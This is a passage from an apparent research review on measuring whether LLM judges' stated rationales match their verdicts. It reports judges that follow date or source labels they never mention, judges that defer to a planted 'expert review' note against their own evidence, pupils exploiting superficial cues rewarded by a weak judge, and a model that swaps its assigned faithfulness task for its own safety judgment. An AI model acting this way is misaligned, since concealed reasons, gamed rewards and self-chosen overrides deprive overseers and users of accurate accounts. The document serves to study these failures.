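Lai and colleagues compare each judge's rationale with a reference rationale, which explains why the better answer is better. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for three collections of comparisons. One, HelpSteer3, includes explanations from human reviewers, which Gemini merged into a single rationale. The other two, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, contain only verdicts, so Gemini received the right verdict and explained it.

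Gemini then graded the judges' rationales in three steps:

1. It picked out the decisive factors in the reference, such as a factual error or an ignored instruction.
2. It checked whether the judge's rationale explicitly identified those factors.
3. It passed or failed the rationale.

If the reference identifies a calculation error, a rationale fails if it criticizes tone or says only vaguely that one answer is more detailed. In the example of the nervous presenter, the rationale about bullet points fails because the reference gives sympathy as the reason for preferring that reply.

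Let *l̂*<sub>i</sub> be the judge's verdict on comparison *i*, *l*<sub>i</sub> the right verdict, and *v*<sub>i</sub> the grade of the rationale, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Spurious correctness is the share of right verdicts whose rationale fails:

S = Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[*l̂*<sub>i</sub> = *l*<sub>i</sub> and *v*<sub>i</sub> = 0] / Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[*l̂*<sub>i</sub> = *l*<sub>i</sub>].

A second measure, the fidelity score, is the share of all *N* comparisons in which both the verdict and the rationale are right:

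F = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1[*l̂*<sub>i</sub> = *l*<sub>i</sub> and *v*<sub>i</sub> = 1] = accuracy × (1 − S).

The table gives results for seven judges on HelpSteer3, including the versions of GPT-5 and Claude that reason at length before answering.

| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Right on both counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.1% | 5.6% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
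| GPT-5 | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (chat) | 75.9% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

RRM-32B is a generative reward model, and Qwen3-14B is a smaller general-purpose model. In 1,000 comparisons, RRM-32B would give about 747 right verdicts, 306 of them with a passing rationale. Qwen3-14B would give about 741 right verdicts, 445 of them with a passing rationale.

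Lai and colleagues then used each of these two judges to train a separate copy of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. For every prompt, the judge compared the smaller model's answer with one that another model had written in advance. The smaller model received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. To keep it from winning just by writing more, they automatically counted its answer as a loss if it was longer than the prewritten one by more than a set limit, which ranged from 40% to 60% depending on length.

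Rewards rose steadily for both the model trained with Qwen3-14B as its judge and the one trained with RRM-32B. On separate tests of maths, science, coding and general conversation, the first model's average rose from 53.9 to 59.1, while the second's collapsed. The researchers suggest that the second model had learned to exploit superficial cues that RRM-32B rewarded.

That explanation is plausible, but the two judges differ in more than their rationales. Lai and colleagues also compared seven judges and found that a judge's fidelity score on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of 0.95 with its pupil's later performance, while the judge's accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37. One judge, RRM-32B, strongly affects the second figure. Recalculating from the published scores of the other six gives 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, so fidelity is still the better predictor, but by a much smaller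 margin.

### When the same model writes the references and grades the rationales

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references and graded the rationales, and it also scored best as a judge. Its lead was especially large on PPE-Preference, where it had no human explanations to work from. There, 1.6% of its right verdicts failed the check, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5 and 8.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both were more accurate. Gemini may give better reasons, but it may also have favored its own style of explanation when grading.

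To validate the grading, people also graded 53 rationales from HelpSteer3. Against these human grades, Gemini's had an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines the share of passed rationales that deserved to pass with the share of deserving rationales that passed. For comparison, a grader that passed everything would score about 0.75 if about 60% of the rationales deserved to pass, as Gemini's own grades suggest. All 53 rationales came from Qwen3-14B, so this check can't show whether Gemini was lenient towards its own rationales.

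The references can also repeat mistakes in the human verdicts. When Gemini had only a human verdict, it had to defend that verdict, and it was instructed to cite tone, brevity or formatting if the answers did not differ in any important way. Suppose human raters preferred an answer mainly because its headings made it look thorough. The reference might then praise the headings, and a judge that was also swayed by them would pass.

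Lai and colleagues acknowledge that two sound rationales for the same verdict can differ. They argue that this rarely matters, because strong models seldom fail the check and so must be converging on the same reasons. But most of the reference rationales came from an LLM that had seen only the verdicts, and an LLM decided what counted as a match. Experts might accept other reasons that LLMs seldom give.

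### Counting the experts' reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* sets a harder test, which measures how many of the experts' reasons a judge finds. Its main data set, HelpSteer3-Atomic, has 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, spread evenly over general conversation, coding, technical subjects and multilingual tasks. GPT-5 split the reviewers' explanations into atomic reasons that each make one specific point. It kept only criticisms of the answers and left out vague remarks, repetitions and points on which the reviewers contradicted each other. Each comparison has three to seven reasons, with an average of 4.4.

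The judge lists five reasons, starting with the most important, and then gives its verdict. Another LLM compares this list with the experts' list and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one of the experts' reasons. Without that rule, "B follows the instructions better" could earn credit for several complaints.

If *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the score for matching expert reason *i* with judge's reason *j*, the score for one comparison is the total of the best possible set of matches π:

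*M* = max<sub>π</sub> Σ<sub>(i,j)∈π</sub> *s*<sub>ij</sub>.

Rationale consistency (RC) is the average share of the experts' reasons that the judge finds. For comparison *k* with *n*<sub>k</sub> expert reasons,

RC = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>k</sub> *M*<sub>k</sub> / *n*<sub>k</sub>.

In one comparison, a user wanted adverts for a product called Tips, with the message that people should play their game in advance to relieve stress. The limit was 100, which the reviewers took to mean characters. They preferred answer B because answer A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though they noted that B left out the idea of playing in advance.

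Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. The larger model, o3, identified three of the four reasons and scored 0.75: some of A's adverts were 110 to 120 characters long, A never named the product, and B was better despite leaving out the required idea. The smaller model credited B for its emoji, its clearly labelled options and a heading that described the adverts as under 100 characters. It apparently relied on the heading without checking the adverts' length, and it scored 0.

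Over the whole data set, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested scored only about 0.4 on rationale consistency.

The scores don't depend much on which LLM does the matching. Replacing a Qwen model with DeepSeek-R1 gave almost the same results. The ranking of the judges was also similar on a second data set, CW-Atomic, which has 207 creative-writing comparisons, with reasons from different annotators.

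### A missing reason is not a bad reason

A judge can score low because it gave poor reasons or because it noticed things the experts left out. One comparison in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* concerns a list of moves for a character in a fighting game. Answer B called the list "novelists" instead of "movelist" and misspelled the character's name, Valencia, as "Valcia". The experts' three reasons included neither mistake, so judges that pointed them out got no credit.

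One judge scored 0 on this comparison even though it mentioned both mistakes. The experts' third reason was that answer B lacked the section on unique abilities. The judge praised answer A for containing every required section, including this one, but didn't mention that B lacked it. A human marker might have given at least partial credit.

The matching can also be too generous. In a question about a Python conversion tool, the experts criticised answer A because its command would block all imports instead of just the unwanted ones. A judge received credit for this point after writing that A failed to mention adjusting imports by hand, which is a different complaint.

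The paper also does not report how many of one expert's reasons another expert would find. A score of 0.4 would be close to human performance if two experts typically shared 45% of their reasons, but if they shared 80%, even the best judges would be missing many reasons that another expert would find.

### Why strong models pass one test and do badly on the other

Gemini 3 Pro's rationales pass Lai and colleagues' check for 94% of its right verdicts on HelpSteer3, but no model finds much more than 40% of the experts' reasons on a data set drawn from the same source. These results are compatible because the two tests measure different things.

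Suppose the experts give four reasons for each of 100 verdicts, and one of the four is decisive. A judge gets 80 verdicts right, and for each of these it names the decisive reason and one other. For the 20 it gets wrong, it names only one minor reason.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correctness | 0 of 80 right verdicts lack the decisive reason | 0% |
| Fidelity score | 80 of 100 are right on both counts | 80% |
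| Rationale consistency | 0.8 × 2/4 + 0.2 × 1/4 | 0.45 |

The judge's rationales are flawless by the first measure, but by the third it seems to miss more than half of what the experts saw. Rationale consistency also includes wrong verdicts, so it gives credit for good observations that led to a bad decision, which spurious correctness ignores. Reasoning and answers can also differ in quality outside judging. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* had an LLM grade the reasoning in 480 attempts at visual puzzles separately from the answers. In 38% of them, either the answer was right and the reasoning flawed, or the answer was wrong despite a sound grasp of the idea.

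A developer who wants to know whether a judge noticed the main point should use the pass-or-fail check. Counting reasons is more informative if the judge's comments will serve as feedback, because a writer needs to hear about every serious fault. Rationale consistency doesn't penalise a judge for adding bad reasons, as long as the good ones fit in its list of five. The pass-or-fail check is stricter, because Gemini was instructed to fail any rationale that invented reasons or conflicted with the reference.

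### Training a judge on verdicts alone

Developers usually train generative reward models by rewarding correct verdicts, regardless of the rationale. Both research groups tested how this affects the rationales by training one version of a model on verdicts alone and another on both verdicts and rationales.

Lai and colleagues trained judges from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In the combined training, a judge earned a reward only if its verdict was right and its rationale passed the check. GPT-OSS-120B graded the rationales during training because so many calls to Gemini would have cost too much. Training the 14B model on verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. The combined training raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered spurious correctness to 29.2%. Across the two models and three benchmarks, training on verdicts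 alone increased spurious correctness in five of six cases and slightly reduced it in the other.

They then used each version of the judges to train a copy of Qwen3-8B, which had an average test score of 53.9 before training. This experiment is fairer than the one with RRM-32B because its judges started from the same model.

| Judge that trained the pupil | Pupil's average with the 8B judge | Pupil's average with the 14B judge |
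|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and rationales | 59.7 | 61.7 |

None of these pupils collapsed. Training a judge on verdicts alone made little difference to its pupil, while adding rationales raised the pupil's average score by about 2 points.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies the reward for the verdict by a score for the rationale. This score rises when the judge finds more of the experts' reasons and puts them near the top of its list. The table shows rationale consistency on both data sets and the share of reasons that cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error.

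| Training | HelpSteer3-Atomic | Creative writing | Reasons citing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 | 93.6% |
| Verdicts only | 0.21 | 0.17 | 45.4% |
| Verdicts and rationales | 0.37 | 0.25 | 98.7% |

The two judges learned to give right verdicts at nearly the same rate. But more than half of the reasons from the judge trained on verdicts alone were vague, such as "the code has a logical error" or "Response B is more detailed". DeepSeek-R1 labelled the faults in each reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that one-sided praise, which describes the merits of one answer without comparing it to the other, rose from 17.8% of reasons to 62.0%. Reasons that concerned only style rose from 3.8% to 26.2%.

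The researchers' explanation is that finding and citing an error takes work that the training doesn't reward, so the model turns to easier cues. The judge may instead still use the evidence but no longer write it down, since nothing rewards it for that. The rationales alone don't show which explanation is right. Results on other benchmarks suggest that at least some of the loss affects the verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the larger of their two models scored 75.7% after training on verdicts and 82.0% after the combined training.

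The combined training also helped the models later trained with these judges. On a creative writing test, the model scored 41.1% before training, 62.0% after training with the judge trained on verdicts alone, and 69.1% after training with the judge given the combined training. On difficult general prompts, the two judges led to closer scores, 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

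How a developer combines the two scores also affects whether the rationale agrees with the verdict. The researchers also trained a judge by adding the scores, with 80% of the weight on the rationale. It did slightly better on the benchmarks than the judge trained with multiplied scores, but its rationale contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the other judge. When the scores are added, a judge can earn most of the reward for a good list of reasons even if the verdict doesn't follow from them.

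### Checks that need no reference

Reference rationales are expensive, and they may leave out good reasons. *Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes DECERT, a system that grades rationales without references. The judge writes its rationale in a fixed form. For each of a set of weighted criteria, it makes an observation about each answer and names a winner or a tie. DECERT then gives the rationale three scores between 0 and 1.

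**Soundness** measures whether the claims are true and follow from each other. An LLM checks every claim against the answers. A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest claim it depends on, so a good inference from a false observation still gets a low score.

**Coverage** measures whether the rationale deals with the important issues. GPT-4o-mini reads the question and the two answers, but not the rationale, and lists up to six issues that should affect the verdict. DECERT then matches the judge's claims to this list, one claim per issue, and gives more weight to the more important issues.

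**Decision support** measures whether the rationale is enough to justify the verdict. Let *d*<sub>k</sub> run from −1, if B is better on criterion *k*, to +1, if A is better. The rationale limits *d*<sub>k</sub> to a range from *L*<sub>k</sub> to *U*<sub>k</sub>, and a criterion that it never mentions keeps the full range. With weights *w*<sub>k</sub> that add up to 1, and *v* equal to +1 for a verdict in favour of A or −1 for B, the margin in the worst case is

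*m* = *v* Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub>(*L*<sub>k</sub> + *U*<sub>k</sub>)/2 − Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub>(*U*<sub>k</sub> − *L*<sub>k</sub>)/2,

and the score is (1 + *m*)/2.

For coding and technical questions, the weights are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. If a rationale shows only that A is more correct, the margin is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20, because B could still win on everything else. Showing that A also follows the instructions better raises the margin to 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30. If the judge adds that the answers tie on completeness and clarity, the margin rises to 0.65, because B can no longer win on either.

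The overall grade is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a zero on any score makes the grade zero.

One of the test questions asked how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10<sup>12</sup> metres. Answer A correctly gave about 6.62 hours. Answer B divided by 3,600 instead of multiplying and got about five minutes. Two rationales correctly favored A. One identified the conversion error. The other described the five-minute figure as factually correct and cited A's use of the standard rounded speed of light as part of the reason for favoring it.

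| Score | Identifies the error | Accepts the wrong figure |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Coverage | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Decision support | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.98 | 0.49 |

Both rationales get full marks for decision support, because both conclude that A is better on the criteria. A simpler check of this kind, used in *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025), would probably have missed the difference too. It hides a model's final answer and asks an LLM reader to work it out from the reasoning. With Qwen2.5-32B, the reader reached a different answer, or none, for 3.0% of responses in English and 13.3% in Korean. Some of that gap may come from translation, since the reader saw the Korean reasoning in English. The rates are also rough, because the reader agreed with people in only 15 of the 24 cases used to check it.

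To test whether DECERT's grades respond to real flaws, Sun and colleagues made five kinds of edit to 2,000 judgments. They counted an edit as detected if the overall grade fell by more than 0.05.

| Edit | Should the grade fall? | How often it fell |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the evidence with invented details | Yes | 89.5% |
| Reverse the verdict but keep the reasons | Yes | 92.0% |
| Remove reasons that support the verdict | Yes | 67.4% |
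| Add a true but minor strength of the losing answer | No | 16.5% |
| Add true but irrelevant details | No | 20.5% |

Omissions are the hardest flaw to detect because DECERT must first identify the important issues. On 500 comparisons with human annotations, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues that people had listed, and the more expensive GPT-4o found 30%. Coverage therefore has much the same problem as rationale consistency, in that a judge may raise a good point that is missing from the list. But here an LLM wrote the list, so any issue that LLMs tend to overlook is likely to be missing from both the list and the rationale.

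DECERT can also produce training data from comparisons in which every sampled rationale reaches the right verdict, which provide no signal for training on verdicts. It pairs the highest-graded rationale with the lowest-graded one and trains the judge to prefer the first. For a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B, adding these pairs to verdict-based training raised the share of RM-Bench comparisons it got right in both orders from 46.7% to 52.9%. This suggests that better rationales can come with less position bias, even though the training never rewarded consistency between the two orders.

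Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, for example by correcting an error. A rationale that depends on the evidence should change with it. After DECERT training, the Llama judge updated its assessment of the issue in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%. In 11.1% of cases, down from 34.0%, it repeated a claim that the edit had made false. But a rationale can describe the new evidence accurately while the verdict still depends on something it never mentions, such as a label naming the author. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not establish whether the rationales reflect how the model decides.

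## Comparing the stated reason with what moved the verdict

A paired test can reveal a reason that a judge's rationale leaves out. The tester shows the judge the same two answers twice, changing only one cue between showings, such as a label describing each answer's author. If the verdict changes, the tester checks whether the rationales mention the cue.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) ran this test on GPT-4o with 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from a Reddit forum. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when a note dated it to 2025 and the second to 1950, but 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. It never mentioned the dates in its rationales, and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

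### Labels that judges follow and labels they mention

A later, larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges on the factual answers and on 100 pairs of short stories. The labels gave each text's source (a human, an expert, an LLM or unknown), its date, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The acknowledgement rate is the share of rationales that mention the label. The table shows the results for dates, with shifts in percentage points towards the newer text.

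| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: date mentioned | Stories: shift | Stories: date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date.

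Qwen followed the dates about as much on stories as on factual answers, but mentioned them far less. This is possibly because a date is a respectable reason for judging a factual answer, since an explanation from 1950 may be out of date, but not for judging a story. The largest shift in the study was also on stories, where Qwen favoured authors labelled as educated by 74 points and mentioned their education in 13% of its rationales.

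The paper defines its shift rate as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap, but its tables report the difference in how often the judge chose the first text. If GPT-4o chose the first text in 72 of 100 pairs before the swap and 42 after, the difference is 30 points, but the share of flipped verdicts could be anywhere from 30%, if every flip favoured the newer date, to 86%, if many flips went the other way. The difference is a better measure of bias because random flips tend to cancel out. With only 100 pairs, though, a difference of 6 or 7 points could easily be chance, and several of the smaller effects are about that size.

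A judge can also mention a label that has little effect on its verdicts. All four combinations occur on the factual answers:

| | Rationales often mention the label | Rationales never mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts shift** | Qwen3-235B on dates (32 points, 57% mentioned) | GPT-4o on dates (30 points) |
| **Verdicts hardly shift** | Qwen3-235B on ethnicity (3 points, 46% mentioned) | GPT-4o on gender (2 points) |

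An auditor who read only the rationales would wrongly suspect that Qwen decided by ethnicity and wrongly rule out that GPT-4o decided by date.

The acknowledgement rates also need some caution because they cover every rationale, including those for verdicts that didn't move. Qwen's 57% therefore doesn't show how often it mentioned the date when the date changed its verdict. Arcuschin and colleagues avoided this problem in their search for unverbalised biases by counting mentions only where the decision flipped. The instructions probably lowered the rates too. They asked for a brief explanation of which answer was better, told judges of factual answers to consider correctness and clarity, and put the verdict before the reason in the output format. A judge that follows this format has already given its verdict when it starts to explain, and a brief explanation leaves little room to discuss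 a date.

Counts of how often responses mention a bias can depend on the counting method. *Beyond Accuracy: Measuring Bias Acknowledgment in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared an LLM's labels and a keyword search with human labels on 50 responses to maths problems. The LLM's labels were consistent with the human ones, while the keyword search overcounted acknowledgements. According to the paper, a response can also name a bias without avoiding it.

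### Judges from 2026

The six judges in that study are now old, and newer ones sometimes mention a misleading cue but treat it as a merit. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) paired answers with the same content and added source labels or evidence blocks to one answer in each pair. The judges could call a tie, which was the right verdict. On one set of 200 pairs, GPT-5.5 instead chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not explain the preference, and labels naming a source had much more effect.

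When these judges preferred the answer with citations, nearly all their rationales mentioned sources or citations, often calling that answer better supported or easier to verify. Their acknowledgement rate would therefore be close to 100%, even though the citations added nothing to the content. Still, a developer whose standard includes ease of checking might give a source label some credit.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that decide whether an AI agent completed a task and can gather their own evidence by running code, querying databases and opening files. The researchers added a note claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached a verdict, which was always the opposite of the judge's own. Up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without the note became wrong, depending on the judge and the data set.

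In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, then deferred to a note from a supposed expert and failed the agent. Brown and colleagues call this over-trust. To measure how often it happened, they had a panel of LLMs compare each judge's work with and without the note. Over-trust accounted for 67% to 75% of the harmful changes in two Claude judges, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Two open models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, more often invented evidence or stopped looking as soon as something seemed to support the note.

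Over-trust is easier to catch than GPT-4o's failure to mention dates, because the judge's text contains the correct finding and the verdict contradicts it. A reader who saw only the verdict and a short summary might still miss it. Longer investigation doesn't seem to help. The Claude judges changed correct verdicts slightly more often when they investigated longer, though those cases may have been harder.

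With a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews, Sonnet changed 5% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones, down from 18%. It also corrected fewer of its wrong verdicts after seeing the note, 12% instead of 30%. That loss is less serious than it looks, because the note always contradicted the judge and was therefore always true when the judge was wrong, so blind deference would also have produced corrections. Brown and colleagues estimate that only about a third of the corrections came from better investigation.

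Some new judges, called typed decision models, return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, so there is no rationale to check. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight of these models alongside seven LLM judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The typed models cost 37 times less than the 2026 LLM judges but were more biased. All eight changed verdicts when the answers were swapped, which the 2026 LLM judges hardly did, and several favoured an answer labelled as the work of a famous model. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. A tester can still plant cues for these models and see whether the verdict changes, but has no stated reason to compare with the result.

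### Fixing the evidence before the preference

If rationales bend to fit verdicts, a developer could make the judge collect its evidence first. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried this with judges that compare two summaries of a document. In most of the tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same LLM, so neither deserved to win by much. The researchers presented them in five ways:

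- without labels
- with labels attributing one summary to an LLM and the other to an older, extractive program
- with those labels inverted
- with a placebo, a credible-looking badge that carries no information
- with inverted labels first, followed by a correction

In the proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support each note. It can't edit these notes later. It then scores the summaries using only the notes, and the weighted scores decide the verdict.

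The tests covered five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the models gave their verdicts directly, they changed 76% to 85% of them after the correction. With Proof-Before-Preference, they changed 5% to 22%. Asking the models to consider the same four criteria without fixing their notes hardly helped, and they still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts. That method did worse than a direct verdict when the researchers padded one summary or made it sound more confident. The criteria may have given the models more ways to justify preferring the padded text, for instance as a more complete summary.

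The large drop after the correction is only partly evidence of better reasons. None of the five conditions tests whether judges change their verdicts when asked again with the same labels, so some of the direct judges may have changed theirs just because the correction seemed to invite a change. The results for inverted labels support this suspicion. A judge that follows labels should move towards the summary they favour, but the direct judges hardly did so when the labels were inverted. Judges using Proof-Before-Preference also called far more ties. Without labels, they called 82% to 94% of near-equal pairs a tie, while the direct judges almost never did. Ties were the right answer for these pairs, but they left fewer preferences that could be reversed.

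Labels affected some explanations even when the verdict stayed the same. When the labels were inverted, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's used language that matched the label, compared with at most 10% for the other three models. Finalizing the notes early may not entirely prevent this, because the judge still sees the labels while writing them and could select evidence to suit the labels. Where possible, hiding the labels until the notes are finished would be safer.

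### Reasoning before the answer

The paired test first became known for showing that models' stated reasons are often unreliable, even when the models reason at length before answering. In a 2023 study cited by Marioriyad and colleagues, Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards particular answers and found that their chains of thought justified those answers without revealing the bias. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic planted hints that gave away an answer. Reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, often used the hints, but their stated reasons rarely mentioned them.

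Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, point out a weakness in simply counting mentions. A model may write that the user is conservative and then argue for the conservative side without ever recording a decision to suit the user. They therefore check whether the chain of thought states an intention to tailor the answer. If *F* is the share of answers that follow the planted preference, and *V* is the share of those whose reasoning states that intention, then

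unverbalised adoption = *F* × (1 − *V*).

For example, if half of the answers follow the preference and the intention to follow it appears in the reasoning for 60% of them, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without that intention appearing in the reasoning.

Gema and colleagues gave 15 open models questions on contested subjects, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's preference appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. It was either summarized plainly or left for the model to infer from raw material. To exclude views the models would have expressed anyway, the researchers counted only cases where the model had taken no firm side when it wasn't shown the preference.

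All 15 models stated the intention less often when the preference came through a tool, and also when they had to infer it. Unverbalised adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool outputs than for user messages. The absolute rates are uncertain, because an LLM decided which chains of thought stated the intention, and a second LLM found more such statements for every model. Both LLMs found the same overall pattern, which is discouraging for judges like those of Brown and colleagues, because they get much of their information from tools.

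Gema and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6 Luna to detect tailored answers. When it saw the reasoning along with the context and final answer, it scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Seeing the reasoning raised the score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message and made no clear difference when the preference came from a tool.

A chain of thought can also state a reason openly and still mislead a reader who doesn't know the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) gave models tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source. When GPT-4o failed, it typically departed from the source without any sign of this in its reasoning. In 65% of its chains of thought, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. The model had replaced the assigned task with its own safety judgment, though its reasoning looks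 responsible.

### When the answer depends on the reasoning

Hints and labels may be an unfair test of chains of thought, because a model can follow a label in one step and doesn't need to write about it. But if a model can't complete a long calculation internally, it has to write down intermediate results and use them. On this view, written reasoning is most informative about tasks that a model can't do without it.

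One way to find such tasks is to alter the reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) inserted a mistake into a model's chain of thought, let the model continue, and checked whether the final answer changed. They also cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer straight away. If the answer stays the same both times, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. The results differed between tasks. In some cases the model clearly relied on its reasoning, often choosing the nearest option when its working led to a result that was not among the options.

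Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, tested whether a model's reasoning can break while its answer stays the same. Their method, MATCHA, has a model answer first and then explain. It adds tokens to the question, up to a fifth of the question's length, chosen to disrupt the explanation but preserve the answer. In one example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally 5 and Jessica 2. With junk words added, a small DeepSeek model still answered 16, the correct total, but its explanation treated some of the junk as a fourth person with two balloons and reached 18.

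When MATCHA inserted carefully chosen tokens, five small models kept the right answer but gave wrong reasoning in 4% to 14% of cases on average across three data sets. A second version, which makes tiny changes to the model's internal representation of the question, gave 6% to 15%. Losing the right answer was often more common than losing only the reasoning. For Llama 3 8B with inserted tokens, 56% of cases kept both the right answer and right reasoning, 14% kept only the answer, and 30% lost the answer. Choosing the tokens carefully mattered less than one might expect. On one set of maths problems, random tokens broke only the reasoning in 10.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for MATCHA.

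Because the models answered first, MATCHA can't show that reasoning written before an answer is equally detached from it. Its accuracy figures support the case for reasoning before answering. When they answered first, the five models got 71% to 85% of one-step maths problems right but only 10% to 25% of problems with several steps, so they evidently could not solve most of the longer problems without writing out the steps. MATCHA's warning therefore applies best to judges that give a verdict and then a rationale, as in several of the studies above.

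The same distinction applies to verdicts. Checking a proof line by line probably requires written work, while preferring one story to another may not, so the judge's text deserves more trust when it checks a proof. But a cue can still affect which steps the judge writes, and those steps can then determine the verdict. A cue can also change the verdict after the reasoning, as it did when the judge confirmed all 200 rows and then failed the agent. Damaging the reasoning shows whether the verdict depends on it, but not whether the reasoning includes everything that affected the verdict.

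Longer reasoning doesn't reliably solve this. In the experiments by Gema and colleagues, unverbalised adoption fell as two GPT-OSS models reasoned more, but DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear change.

### Moral language and moral choices

A mismatch can sometimes appear without a planted cue, when a model's argument doesn't fit its choice. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas, including the trolley problem. LLM judges classified more than 600 responses using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the responses, compared with about 20% of typical human reasoning.

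The models' stated reasoning was broadly consistent with their choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some models argued from high principles and then made choices that the researchers associated with following rules or meeting social expectations. This gap between reasoning and choice was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest for large models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek R1.

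A mismatch between the moral stage of an AI's argument and the stage of its choice is weaker evidence than a paired test, partly because Kohlberg's stages describe why someone makes a choice. A person can refuse to steal a drug out of fear of prison or out of respect for everyone's rights, so assigning a stage to the refusal itself is debatable. Even a real mismatch wouldn't show what determined the choice. A tester would still have to change something in the dilemma, such as who benefits, and see whether the choice and the argument changed together.

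### Predicting the next verdict

A more practical standard is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Researchers call this counterfactual simulatability. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, show a reader a yes/no question and a model's answer, then ask the reader to predict the model's answer to a changed version of the question. "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" The reader does this with and without the model's explanation, and the explanation's usefulness is

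Δ = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Explanations helped both people and LLMs acting as readers. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average for a weaker LLM and about 15 for a stronger one, which already predicted well without help. Some of the gain may come from readers making more predictions rather than better ones, because the LLMs could decline to predict. On one kind of question, the weaker LLM's accuracy without explanations was 40.5%, below what guessing would achieve.

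Chains of thought were no more useful than explanations written after the answer. The weaker reader gained 30.2 points with chains of thought and 31.5 with later explanations, and the stronger reader gained 14.9 and 15.6. So an explanation written after the answer can still be informative. It may show what the model believes about birds, for example, even if it is a poor record of how the model reached its answer.

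The measured benefit also depended on how the researchers changed the questions. Replacing a key term with a related one gave the weaker reader the largest gains in four of six settings. Changing words such as "all" and "some" was among the most reliable tests for the stronger reader.

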